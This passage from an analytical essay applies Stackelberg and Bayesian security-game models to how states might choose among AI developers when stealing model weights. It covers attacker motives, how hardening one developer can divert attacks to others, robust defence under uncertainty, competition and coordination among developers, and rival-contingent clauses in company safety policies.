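Stackelberg models with such values exist, though not for AI developers. *Non-additive Security Games* (2016) gives the attacker a value for the whole set of targets it hits, minus the cost of the attacks, and mentions an earlier model of a power grid in which the damage depends on which consumers lose power. Wang and Shroff show that any such game is equivalent to an optimisation problem over the defender's possible allocations, which is only sometimes easy to solve. For an analyst of AI theft, estimating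 the values is the bigger obstacle. With twelve developers, additive values require twelve numbers, but a fully general value function requires 4,095, one for every combination of stolen models. In practice, the analyst will have to assume a simple shape for the function, and that shape depends on why the state wants the models.

### What a state might want from a stolen model

In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee lists several reasons to steal weights and doubts many of them. He thinks a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and scale to compete with the developer on price. Selling the weights to other governments might bring in $100 million or more, but perhaps much less if freely available models are only a few months behind. He takes two motives more seriously: using a model without its safeguards,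 for instance for mass surveillance or weapons development, and getting a model that its developer has not yet released.

The next table turns some possible motives into valuations for a state with one operation. The numbers are again invented.

| What the state wants | Value of A, B and C | State attacks, before → after | Expected thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch up, when it already has a model of quality 5 | 5, 1, 0 | A → A | 0.3 → 0.1 |
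| A military tool that needs A's model | 10, 0, 0 | A → A | 0.3 → 0.1 |
| A military tool that A's or B's model could provide | 10, 10, 0 | B → B | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| A model for wide use, after running costs of 5, 1 and 0.5 | 5, 5, 2.5 | B → B | 0.4 → 0.4 |

None of these four motives leads to displacement. Under the first two, the state values A's model so much more than B's that it keeps targeting A. Under the last two, it would never have attacked A. Displacement requires a state that prefers A's model but would accept B's, which is a fairly natural attitude but only one of several.

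**Capability lead.** In the first row, 10, 6 and 3 measure model quality, and the state's gain from a theft is that quality minus the quality of what it already has. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, so a state usually gains something by stealing a closed model. A good open model reduces the gain from stealing B's model proportionally more than the gain from stealing A's. If the state already has a model of quality *g*, it still attacks the hardened A when 0.1 × (10 − *g*) is more than 0.4 × (6 − *g*), which is true when *g* is above about 4.7. Better public models might therefore make hardening the leader more effective, as well as leaving less to steal. With several operations, a state that wants to catch up gains mainly from the best model it steals, so the models'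 values overlap.

**Military use.** A particular task, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, may require a certain level of capability and little more. The value function is then a step: models below that level are worth nothing, and models above it are all worth about the same. Once the state has one adequate model, a second adds little. In this case, A's hardening cut the state's expected gain by only 4%, provided all three models were good enough. A state with many different military uses might still want several models if each were better at something.

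**Research insight.** Banerjee expects a thief to learn little from the weights alone about how to build the next model, except perhaps where the developer trained the model on internal documents. The thief could gain more by using an unreleased model to do research. In his hypothetical case, a lagging country steals a model that makes AI research five times faster and uses it to speed up its own work. Only the fastest such model matters much, so these values overlap too. Algorithmic insights are different, because a method from one developer may work only with a method from another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, or dividing insights so that few people or systems have a complete one. If this works, a thief needs several pieces before any of them is worth much, and the values become complementary. But two developers may have discovered the same method independently,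 in which case stealing it again adds nothing.

**Denial to rivals.** Copying a model doesn't take it away from its owner, so a state can deny its rivals only sole possession. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a successful thief could erase years of technological advantage. A state that wanted to end a rival country's lead would care about the leader's model and very little about the others, as in the second row of the table. If it wanted to hurt several companies commercially, adding up the values would be more reasonable, because each theft would harm a different company. Publishing the stolen weights would probably hurt the owners most, but Banerjee doubts that a state would do this, because admitting the theft would harm it diplomatically.

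**Ability to run the model.** The last row of the table assumes that A's model is so large and expensive to run that it loses its advantage over B's. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that if the scale of training levels off, stolen weights are worth only what it would cost to train a similar model, and estimates that this cost has been falling about fourfold a year. If all three valuations fell equally, the state would still prefer the same developer, but a fixed cost per operation would be a stronger deterrent. A state with enough chips to run only one large model has little use for a second, so a chip shortage pushes the value function towards the best-model-only shape.

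A state's attitude to risk can matter as much as its motive. The running example assumes that the state is indifferent between a certain gain of 3 and a 30% chance of 10. Qian, Haskell and Tambe, in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, point out that earlier security games made the same assumption, although studies have found that some attackers, including terrorist groups, dislike risk. A standard way to model this dislike is to take the square root of each valuation. An operation then scores 0.95 against A, 0.98 against B and 1.21 against C, so the state attacks C from the start and hardening A makes no difference. An intelligence service that runs many operations can absorb a failure more easily than a small group can, but officials who stake a whole programme on one theft may well prefer the easier target.

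### Defending against unknown values

A state is unlikely to reveal its motives, so the defender has to choose without knowing them. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) model this situation in *Choosing What to Protect*. The attacker knows how much it values each site, sees the defences and strikes one site, while the defender has only a probability distribution over the attacker's valuations. Bier (2005), a draft with the same title, explains the results without the derivations.

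The attacker's payoff from site *i* is *aᵢ* × *pᵢ*, where *aᵢ* is the value it places on the site, so it chooses as the state in the running example does. The defender loses *dᵢ* from a successful attack there, and *dᵢ* may differ from *aᵢ*. Each extra unit of spending on a site lowers *pᵢ* by less than the one before, and no amount brings it to zero. Under these assumptions there is one equilibrium, and neither side randomises. The attack still looks random to the defender, who doesn't know the valuations that determine it.

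The defender's best choice is sometimes to leave a site completely undefended, even if an attack there would certainly succeed. This happens when the site is worth much less than the others and the budget is tight. If C's model were worth 2 instead of 3, for example, a state with one operation would expect only 2.0 from C even with no security there, and would still prefer B at 2.4. Money spent on C's security would then do nothing to prevent a theft as long as B's security stayed the same. Bier criticised an American grant formula on these grounds because it guaranteed every US state a minimum share of counter-terrorism money. An official in a rural county complained of receiving equipment that Seattle needed more.

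A site can also be too secure. Suppose a government thinks A's model is equally likely to be worth 10 or 30 to the attacking state, and knows the other valuations. The table shows the expected number of thefts for a state with one operation.

| Chance of success against A | If A is worth 10 | If A is worth 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
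| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Hardening A to 0.1 helps on average, because a state that values A's model at 30 keeps attacking it and usually fails. Hardening it further, to 0.05, drives that state to B too, which makes matters worse even if the extra security is free. Bier says that any site, however important, can be given too much security compared with the others. This conclusion assumes that the defender cares enough about an attack on the other site. If a theft from B did a tenth of the harm of one from A, a government would be glad to see the attack move.

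Bier illustrates the importance of the attacker's values with a hypothetical technology that makes a skyscraper invulnerable but is so expensive that only owners of buildings with more than 100 storeys can afford it. If terrorists want to destroy a few famous buildings, protecting those buildings may end the threat. But if they are content with a building of 99 storeys, the technology benefits the owners of the tallest buildings and almost nobody else. An AI developer whose model is far ahead of the rest is like the famous building, while one of several developers with similar models is like a building just over 100 storeys tall.

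The attacker's outside option is what it can get by not attacking. Bier writes it as a cost *K* that the expected payoff from an attack must exceed. *K* can include the direct cost of the attack, expected retaliation, the loss of foreign aid or goodwill, and the chance to attack someone else instead. As *K* rises, the best level of defence can rise and then fall. The range found earlier for the cost of an operation shows why. Hardening A deters the state only when *K* is between 2.4 and 3.0. If *K* is lower, hardening A displaces the attack, and if *K* is higher, there was no attack to prevent.

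Security is therefore most useful against an attacker that is close to giving up. Bier observes that allied countries spend little on defending themselves against each other, since each already has strong reasons not to attack. A government can also try to raise *K*, for example by making retaliation more credible, which affects the state's calculation for every developer at once. It is uncertain how well this would work against espionage, because a state that expects to remain undetected has little reason to fear retaliation.

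Bier and her colleagues also find that the defender prefers its allocation to be public. It could announce whatever allocation it would have chosen in secret, so announcing leaves it no worse off and may let it steer the attacker. Bier notes an exception for attackers whose valuations depend on the defence. Some hackers enjoy breaking into well-protected systems, and other attackers may infer from strong security that something valuable is inside. If A's hardening convinced the state that its model was worth more than 30 instead of 10, the state would expect more than 3.0 from A even at a success probability of 0.1. It would keep attacking A and expect a higher payoff than before the hardening.

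### Several types of attacker

A government may find it easier to imagine a few types of attacker than a distribution over every possible valuation. It can then use a Bayesian Stackelberg game, which Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) define in *Playing Games for Security*. The defender assigns each attacker type a probability, then chooses a single strategy without knowing which type it faces. Each type makes its best response to that strategy, and the defender maximises its average payoff, weighted by the probabilities.

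Suppose two types of state each run one operation. A frontier-seeking state values the three models at 30, 6 and 3. The other type needs only a competent model and values all three at 6, so it attacks C, where it is most likely to succeed. A government can pay to harden either A, which cuts an attack's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.1, or C, which cuts it from 0.7 to 0.3. The table shows the expected number of thefts.

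| Government pays for | Frontier-seeking state | State that needs any model | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| A's security | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| C's security | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

If the two types of state are equally likely, the government prevents more thefts by paying for C's security, although the second type then attacks B instead. It should pay for A's security only if the chance of facing the frontier-seeking type is above 60%. These results treat every theft as equally bad. If thefts from A, B and C did harm of 10, 6 and 3, paying for C's security would increase expected harm, because it would move attacks to B's more dangerous model.

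With the same numbers, if the government learned from intelligence which type of state it faced, it could always pay to harden the right developer, and the average would fall from 0.35 to 0.25. This reduction of 0.10 equals the gain from hardening A without knowing the type. Bier mentions other researchers' suggestion that intelligence may sometimes be more cost-effective than defence against particular attacks, and these invented numbers are consistent with it.

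The Los Angeles airport police used such a game to represent smugglers, criminals and terrorists, whose aims differ. In a test with two types of adversary, Pita and colleagues found that the recommended mix of checkpoints hardly changed as the probability of facing one type went from 10% to 90%. This is reassuring for the airport, but it doesn't carry over to the A, B, C example, where the recommendation switches at 60%. The police divide patrol time among all their checkpoints, so one mix can work tolerably well against both types. A government that can harden only one developer has to pick one, and the best choice depends on which type of attacker it faces.

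Bayesian games become hard to solve as the number of attacker types grows. The traditional method treats every combination of the types' responses as one action of a single attacker, so ten types choosing among three developers would produce 59,049 combinations. DOBSS, a method from Paruchuri and colleagues, avoids listing them by handling each type separately within one optimisation problem. In Pita and colleagues' test on airport data, DOBSS solved games with four types within 80 seconds, while an older method could not solve games with more than two types in 20 minutes.

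The standard version also assumes that only one attacker appears. But several states may attack in the same year, and the losses from theft then add up instead of being averaged over possible attackers. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) includes a model with several attackers, whose private types and attack intensities can be correlated. Such correlation seems likely among states, since the ones that most want the best model may also have the largest budgets. In *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain*, Hausken (2014) treats the resources and valuations of an attacker choosing between two assets as unknown. He finds conditions under which the defender prefers to spend less and accept a higher chance that an attack succeeds at both assets.

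### Ranges and worst cases

All of these methods need probabilities, and nobody has a record of past thefts to estimate them from. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014) make this objection in *Stop the Compartmentalization* about counter-terrorism, where a defender may lack the data to form a probability distribution. The alternative is robust optimisation, which picks the strategy with the best worst case within stated limits.

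*Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) uses a range for each of the attacker's payoffs, without assuming which values in the range are more likely. The method first finds the targets the attacker could choose, called the potential attack set. Whatever its true valuations, the attacker can get at least the highest of the targets' minimum payoffs, so the set contains every target whose maximum payoff is at least that high.

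Suppose each valuation in the running example could be up to 20% too high or too low. Before A hardens, the state's expected takes have these ranges:

| Developer | Lowest expected take | Highest expected take |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.40 | 3.60 |
| B | 1.92 | 2.88 |
| C | 1.68 | 2.52 |

Attacking A is worth at least 2.40 to the state. B and C could each be worth more than that, so the state might attack any of the three. If the errors were at most 10%, A would be worth at least 2.70 and B at most 2.64, and only A would be a possible target. Valuing an AI model to within 20% would be impressively accurate, so predicting with confidence which developer a state will attack requires either very good information or a large gap between the developers.

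With the 20% ranges, the worst case before hardening is an attack on C, with 0.7 expected thefts. Hardening A doesn't improve this. If C instead improves its security so that an attack on it yields 0.3 expected thefts, its highest expected take falls to 1.08. C then drops out of the set of possible targets, and the worst case becomes an attack on B, with 0.4 expected thefts. Kiekintveld and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the defense with the best worst case. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of targets, so it is quick even for thousands of them.

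Worst-case methods can be too cautious. In the example with two types of state, the worst result is 0.7 thefts if the government pays for A's security and 0.4 if it pays for C's, so a government following a worst-case rule always pays for C's. Yet if it is 90% sure that it faces the frontier-seeking type, paying for A's security would give an average of 0.16 thefts, compared with 0.31 for C's. The simplest worst-case rule assumes that the attacker might do anything, and Nguyen and colleagues call its recommendations extremely conservative.

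A compromise is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available against the attacker that appears. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey, describes a method of this kind for protecting wildlife, forests and fisheries when the attackers' payoffs are known only as ranges. In the example, paying for A's security risks a regret of 0.3, if the state needs any model, while paying for C's risks 0.2, if the state is frontier-seeking. The rule therefore also favours C, but less strongly, and the choice would switch to A if A's hardening prevented slightly more than 0.3 thefts by the frontier-seeking type.

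Most of this work assumes that one defender controls all the protection. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) instead looks for arrangements among several defenders that remain stable when the estimates of the game's parameters are slightly wrong. With AI developers, the estimates are likely to be more than slightly wrong. A government that knows little about a state's motives can still look for measures that help under most of them, and raising the security of A, B and C together is more likely to do so than raising A's alone. If every developer halved the state's chance of success, the developers would rank the same by expected take however the state valued them, and a state with one operation would attack the same developer as before, with half the chance of success.

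## What happens when each developer chooses its own security, and what would a coordinator change?

When every developer can respond to the others, each has a reason to stay slightly better protected than the rest, because the state then attacks another developer. This competition can lead developers to buy more security than their own losses justify. They may still buy less than society needs, because most of the harm from a stolen model may fall on other people.

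### How developers outbid each other

In the simplest model of Lou and colleagues, *n* defenders have one target each. The victim of a successful attack loses *v*. Full coverage costs *c*, and partial coverage *q* costs *q* × *c*. The attacker sees everyone's coverage and always attacks exactly once, striking the target with the least coverage and picking at random if several tie.

Suppose five developers would each lose 10 from a theft and can each buy full coverage for 4. If all five have coverage of 0.5, each expects to lose 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1. A developer that raises its coverage to 0.51 pays another 0.04 and avoids this expected loss, because the attacker will choose one of the other four. Those four now face a higher risk, so they have a stronger reason to raise their own coverage.

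The general proof has three steps:

1. In an equilibrium, every defender has the same coverage. A defender with more than the minimum faces no attack, so it could save money by cutting back a little.
2. The common level cannot be below full coverage. At any lower level *q*, each defender expects to lose *v*(1 − *q*) ÷ *n*. It can avoid this by adding a small amount of coverage, *δ*, at a cost of *cδ*. However close *q* is to 1, some *δ* is small enough to be worth buying.
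3. Full coverage is an equilibrium if *v* is at least *c*. A defender that drops to a lower level, *q*′, saves *c*(1 − *q*′). But it is now the weakest target, so the attack comes to it and it expects to lose *v*(1 − *q*′).

In the example, all five developers end up with full coverage and pay 20 in total. This prevents one theft, which would have caused a loss of 10. A planner who ran all five companies and cared only about their losses would therefore buy no security. Partial coverage would also be worse than none, because at a common coverage of *q* the total cost is 20*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 10*q*. In general, this planner buys full coverage if *v* is at least *n* × *c*, and otherwise buys none.

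Lou and colleagues measure the waste by the price of anarchy, which here is the total cost when defenders choose separately divided by the planner's total cost. It is 2 in the example and would be 4 with ten developers. It also rises if each defender has several targets, because the attacker looks for the least protected target across all defenders. If each of the five developers had two models to protect, together they would spend 40 to avoid a single loss of 10.

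When *v* is less than *c*, there is no equilibrium. At full coverage, a developer would save more by dropping its protection than it would lose from the theft. At any lower common level, each developer would gain by raising its coverage above the others'. Lou and colleagues therefore look for the approximate equilibrium in which a developer has the least to gain by changing its coverage. In it, each developer chooses a coverage of *v* ÷ *c* and spends *v*, as much as it would lose from a theft. The most a developer can then gain by changing is *v*(*c* − *v*) ÷ (*c* × *n*), which shrinks as the number of developers grows. This is a weaker prediction than an equilibrium, because every developer still has some reason to change its coverage.

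### Too much security or too little?

People who study AI developers usually complain instead that the developers buy too little security. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, thought that the leading models of the time needed level 3 security on RAND's scale, mainly because criminals might steal and spread them. He believed Google DeepMind's claim to have reached level 2 and guessed that OpenAI was slightly above it. These are one outsider's judgements from August 2025, but they don't suggest that companies are racing towards full coverage.

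Both claims can be true because a developer bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose a theft does harm of 100 in total and the developer bears 1 of it. For the developer, *v* is 1, so the approximate equilibrium coverage is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. A planner who counts all the harm buys full coverage, because fully covering five developers at 4 each costs 20, which is less than the harm of 100. The table gives four cases for five developers at the same cost of coverage. Total cost is spending on security plus expected harm to everyone.

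| Developer's own loss | Loss to everyone, including the developer | Coverage: separate / planner | Total cost: separate / planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 / 0 | 20 / 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 / 0 | 5.75 / 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 / 1 | 20 / 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 / 1 | 80 / 20 |

When developers bear 1 of a loss of 100, together they spend 5 on protection against a theft that would cost them only 1. This is more than is in their own interest but far too little for society, which still expects to lose 75. When they bear 10 of the 100, their rivalry leads to the same result a planner would choose.

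In this model, a government could therefore get full coverage by making developers liable for only 4 of the 100 in harm they might cause. But the developers also have to expect the attack. A developer that would lose 10 but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the state will attack anyone behaves like one that would lose 1.

### What the certain attack leaves out

The attacker in this model strikes even when every target has full coverage and the attack is bound to fail. Security can divert or defeat the attack but never deter it, so the model leaves out deterrence, the main benefit that Shavell's households gain by acting together. This omission matters a great deal for the finding that developers waste money.

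Suppose a theft is worth 10 to the state and an operation costs it 6. The state gives up once every developer has coverage of 0.4, because its expected take is then 6, no more than the operation costs. Developers stop there, since more security would gain them nothing and less would attract the attack. The five developers pay 8 in total, which is less than the loss of 10 from a theft and exactly what a planner would choose. If an operation costs the state only 4, the developers raise coverage to 0.6 and pay 12. That is more than the loss from a theft, so a planner would accept the theft instead. Competition between developers is therefore more wasteful when attacks are cheap.

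Full coverage is also unrealistic, since no developer can buy perfect security. If the best protection available stops 80% of attacks, all five developers buy it, and none can buy more protection than the others. They pay 16 for security and still expect to lose 2.

A more general version of Lou and colleagues' model includes the damage done by a failed attack, such as the cost of cleaning up afterwards. Including this damage makes the competition stronger. Suppose a developer loses 5 from a theft and 2 from a failed attempt, and full coverage costs 4. Full coverage is now an equilibrium, even though it costs more than the 3 it saves when an attack comes. Each developer pays 4 and has a one-in-five chance of losing 2, for an expected total of 4.4. A developer that dropped all its protection would lose 5 for certain.

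In this version, the price of anarchy no longer grows without limit if each defender bears some loss even when nobody attacks it. The extra loss increases the total cost with or without a planner, which brings the ratio between the two totals closer to 1. Lou and colleagues call this result surprising and significant, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because the amount wasted still rises by *c* with each additional developer.

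### When developers share suppliers

Developers may use the same cloud companies, software and contractors, so a break-in at one can lead to a break-in at another. One developer's security then helps the others, even though it pushes attacks towards them.

Suppose a theft from any of the five developers spreads to each of the other four with probability 0.9 through a shared supplier. A developer whose model is stolen again loses 10, but coverage now comes in steps of 0.1 that cost 0.4 each. If no developer has any coverage, each loses its model with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. If one developer buys a step, the attacker targets another, but the theft still spreads to the first with probability 0.90. The step reduces that developer's expected loss by 0.2 and costs 0.4, so no developer buys it. Their expected losses total 46, although full coverage for all five would cost 20.

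Full coverage would also be stable if the developers could reach it. A developer that then gave up one step would save 0.4, but the attacker would target it and it would expect to lose 1. A coordinator would only need to get all the developers to move together, not police them forever. Hardening the shared supplier could also help, as spending on border defence does in Powell's model.

Lou and colleagues studied this kind of interdependence by simulation. They used three kinds of artificial network with 64 linked targets, plus parts of real power grids. A successful attack on one target could spread along the links. The researchers divided the targets among different numbers of defenders. They could not solve these games exactly, so they let each defender in turn choose its best response, repeated this from many starting points and kept the most stable result.

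When attacks rarely spread, more defenders meant more overspending, and the worst results came when each defender had a single target. When attacks spread easily in the artificial networks, a moderate number of defenders spent far too little. Each had several linked targets and gained little by pushing an attack from one to another, and the most important targets often lay on the border between two defenders' areas, where neither found it worthwhile to protect them. With 64 defenders and one target each, the result came close to the planner's, because each defender wanted to push the attack elsewhere and they again tried to outspend one another.

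A handful of AI developers, each with several data centres and suppliers, looks more like the moderate case than like 64 separate owners. That is a reason to expect underinvestment in security, but only if break-ins spread easily from one developer to another, and there seems to be no public estimate of how often they do. In the power grids, overspending was more common than underinvestment even when attacks spread fairly easily.

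### Which developer does the state attack in a tie?

The usual rule, that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, fails when several developers each want the attack to go somewhere else. Song and colleagues note that, oddly, the rule would also let a defender change nothing and still expect the attacker to move to a different target.

Ties are hard to avoid, because good defences leave the best targets equally attractive. *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) therefore assumes that each defender expects the attacker to break ties against it. If developers A and B are equally attractive, each plans for an attack on itself, so neither does worse than it planned for, whichever one the attacker chooses.

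In Gan and colleagues' model, any defender can guard any target, and defenders may disagree about which targets matter most. Their examples include countries that patrol the same waters against illegal fishing. For AI, the closest parallel is probably several allied governments that each help to protect the same developers. Gan and colleagues show that an exact equilibrium may not exist, and that deciding whether one exists is computationally hard. But for any amount above zero, however small, there is an approximate equilibrium in which no defender can gain more than that amount by changing its strategy. An efficient method can find the strategies that these equilibria approach as the amount shrinks.

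Lou and colleagues could not always make the remaining gain that small. A likely reason is that defenders in their model pay for security, while Gan and colleagues' defenders have a fixed number of guards and save nothing by leaving them idle. AI developers also pay for their own security, so Lou and colleagues' model fits them better on this point.

Gan and colleagues picture the defenders' problem as a row of water tanks, one for each target. The water represents coverage, and a higher surface means a lower expected payoff for the attacker at that target. The tanks differ in width because the same amount of coverage reduces the attacker's payoff more at some targets than at others. If pipes connect the tanks, the water settles at one level, and all the targets whose tanks hold water are equally attractive to the attacker. A tank's floor is higher when the attacker would gain less from that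 target without protection, so a tank with a high enough floor stays dry.

*Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* objects that these pessimistic defenders expect attacks on different targets, although there will be only one attack. A tiny error in the attacker's estimated payoffs would also break the tie and could change the result completely. The paper assumes instead that the attacker usually, but not always, picks the best target.

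This weakens the bidding among the five developers. Suppose again that there is no shared supplier, and that one percentage point more coverage than the others cuts a developer's chance of facing the attack from 20% to 19.6%, rather than to zero. The bidding then stops at a coverage of 0.5, where another point would cost 0.04 and save only 0.04, half by making the attack less likely to come and half by making it more likely to fail. If the extra point cut the chance to 18.4%, the bidding would continue to 0.875.

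### What a planner would do for A, B and C

A planner could apply the tank method to the running example. When A hardened alone, it cut the state's chance of success by 0.2. Suppose the planner can divide that 0.2 cut among the three developers, a cut of a given size costs the same at each, and the state can run one operation.

The planner starts with A, whose expected take of 3.0 is the highest. A cut of 0.06 lowers it to B's 2.4. Further cuts of 0.03 at A and 0.05 at B bring both down to C's 2.1. The remaining 0.06 is enough to lower all three to 2.0.

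| Developer | Total cut | Chance of success, before → after | Expected take, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.300 → 0.200 | 3.0 → 2.0 |
| B | 0.067 | 0.400 → 0.333 | 2.4 → 2.0 |
| C | 0.033 | 0.700 → 0.667 | 2.1 → 2.0 |

The state's best take falls to 2.0, compared with 2.4 when A hardens alone. No other division of the 0.2 lowers it further, because pushing the take from one developer below 2.0 would leave the take from another above 2.0.

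The expected number of thefts now depends on how the state breaks the tie. It is 0.2 if the state attacks A, 0.33 if it attacks B and 0.67 if it attacks C. If the state chooses at random, the average is 0.4, the same as when A hardens alone. A planner who wants fewer thefts can leave the chance that an attack on A succeeds at 0.201. The state then strictly prefers A, with an expected take of 2.01, and the expected number of thefts is 0.201.

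That may be the wrong choice if a theft from A does much more harm than a theft from B or C. Suppose thefts from A, B and C do harm of 10, 2 and 1. An attack on A then does expected harm of 2.0, while an attack on B or C does about 0.67. The planner should leave B or C slightly exposed instead, even though this leads to more thefts.

The even split is also designed for a state with one operation.

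| Operations | State's take: nobody hardens | A alone | Planner's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

If the state can run three operations, it attacks every developer, so the best use of the 0.2 is to protect the model the state values most. A planner who expected a small attacker but faced a large one would have done better to leave everything to A.

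### Could developers coordinate without being forced to?

A may not welcome the planner's help, because A would have to accept a higher risk for the benefit of others. If A hardens alone while B and C do nothing, its risk falls to zero. Under the planner's split, its risk is 0.067 if the state breaks ties at random and about 0.2 if the planner steers the attack towards A.

Gan, Elkind and colleagues studied the general form of this conflict in *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* (2020). In their model, defenders hand their guards to a central authority, report how much they care about each target and let a fixed rule allocate the guards. Pooling helps defenders avoid overlapping patrols. Two patrol boats that each visit a site half the time cover it 75% of the time if they act independently, but all of the time if they take turns.

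A good rule should choose an allocation that can't be changed to help one defender without hurting another. It should also leave every defender at least as well off as without coordination, and give none of them a reason to lie about their preferences. Gan and colleagues show that no rule can meet all three conditions when there are three or more targets. For example, a rule that always follows one chosen defender's wishes gives nobody a reason to lie, but the others may prefer to stay out.

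Gan and colleagues have a workable rule for defenders who tell the truth. It calculates what would happen without coordination, then searches for the allocation with the highest total payoff that leaves no defender worse off than that. However, this assumes that the authority controls the guards. An example with three defenders and five targets shows that if the authority can only make recommendations, no rule can avoid waste, leave nobody worse off and also give every defender a reason to follow its advice. Gan and colleagues conclude that voluntary coordination may not be enough.

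AI developers would have a similar reason to lie. If the planner steers attacks towards the least harmful theft, every developer gains by exaggerating the harm from a theft of its own model. A government could check some of these claims by testing the AI models itself. It could also pay developer A to accept a higher risk, whereas the defenders in these game models cannot pay each other. Payments might make agreement much easier, but they would give developers another reason to exaggerate.

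Mutzari, Gan and Kraus, in *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games*, ask instead which groups of defenders would stay together. A coalition pools its guards and acts as a single defender. An arrangement is stable if no group can leave and make all its members better off. Mutzari and colleagues prove that a coalition of all the defenders can always be stable, and give an efficient method for finding a suitable allocation.

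Their proof assumes that those who remain will take revenge by arranging their guards so that at least one leaver gains nothing. Mutzari and colleagues admit that this threat may not be credible, because revenge can also hurt those who take it. *Robust Solutions* finds that under stricter definitions of stability there may be no stable arrangement. For AI developers, a more believable penalty would be for a departing company to lose access to shared warnings about attacks or to government money for security, because neither loss would require the remaining developers to weaken themselves.

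### Do developers' own policies depend on their rivals?

In the simplest model, a developer's best choice depends on its rivals' security, and several companies' published safety policies have also made room for this. Stein-Perlman collected the clauses in force in August 2025:

- **OpenAI** could adjust its safeguards if it confirmed that another developer had released a comparably dangerous system without similar ones. It would have to say so publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
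- **Google DeepMind** said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.
- **Anthropic** might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also press the American government to regulate.
- **xAI** had no such clause.

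Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The unconditional part includes at least the ASL-3 protections, which include security controls, for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to promote the industry-wide recommendations but does not commit to following them alone, although the old policy presented some of them as its own commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, both still address rivals in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

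OpenAI's clause may change. It is part of the company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

These clauses cover safeguards in general, including measures against misuse by customers as well as theft. Applied to security, OpenAI's condition would let a developer stay just above its weakest rival, which is roughly what the simplest model predicts. If every developer had such a clause, the least protected company with a comparable model could set the standard for all of them. The condition does stop two companies from taking turns dropping below each other's security, since only the better protected one may relax.

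The clauses rest on the argument that one more poorly protected model adds little risk. This argument is strongest when stolen models are close substitutes, and weaker if each theft gives the state something new or if the state wants one particular model. The unconditional commitments may also be too weak to prevent theft by states. Stein-Perlman reports that in 2025 Anthropic claimed to be well protected against organised criminals and corporate spies. Its plan for stopping state attackers belonged to the next level up, ASL-4.

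Stein-Perlman does not want even a safety-focused company to adopt RAND's level 5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would rush it. He would rather developers show that their security is relatively good and coordinate on improving it. When developers share suppliers and nobody wants to go first, a promise to harden if others do could help, provided that someone can check whether the others have done so.

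## Do state attackers observe and best-respond as the model assumes?

In the running example, when A strengthens its security, the state attacks B instead because it sees the change, expects it to last and always picks the better target. A real state may see only part of a developer's security, and that security may change during the attack. The state may also choose badly, or find that switching targets isn't worth the effort.

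### What can a state see?

Anyone can watch a police checkpoint from the road, but much of a developer's security, such as who can open the files that hold the weights, is invisible from outside. To learn more, a state can read the company's published policies and job advertisements, recruit an employee or probe the network. Korzhyk and colleagues cite a terrorist manual as evidence that attackers get much of their planning information from public sources. They also accept that an attacker may act without studying the defences if doing so would take substantial resources and it has no insider to ask.

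If the state doesn't notice A's hardening, it keeps attacking A, and the expected number of thefts falls from 0.3 to 0.1 instead of rising to 0.4. Hidden hardening doesn't divert attacks, just as hidden precautions don't in Shavell's model. If the state learns of the hardening with probability *r*, the expected number of thefts is 0.1 + 0.3*r*, so hardening reduces thefts as long as *r* is below two thirds.

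But the state can switch to B after noticing only part of A's improvement. It switches once it thinks its chance of success against A is below 0.24, which is 30% of the way from 0.3 to 0.1. A rumour that A has moved its weights to a more secure facility might be enough.

Bier and her colleagues found that a defender who controls every site prefers to publish its defences. A government that can harden only A may prefer to keep the hardening secret if it expects the attacker to switch targets, and to publish it if it expects the attacker to give up. When an operation costs 2.5, for example, a state that sees A's hardening gives up, while one that doesn't see it attacks A and succeeds one time in ten. Kim and colleagues call it conservative to assume that the attacker observes the defences, but in this case the assumption makes the outcome look better than it might be.

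### When does observation not matter to the defender?

In many games, a leader who is wrong about whether it is being watched gets a lower payoff as a result. The smallest example from Korzhyk and colleagues resembles the one at the start, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays *c* | Follower plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays *a*** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
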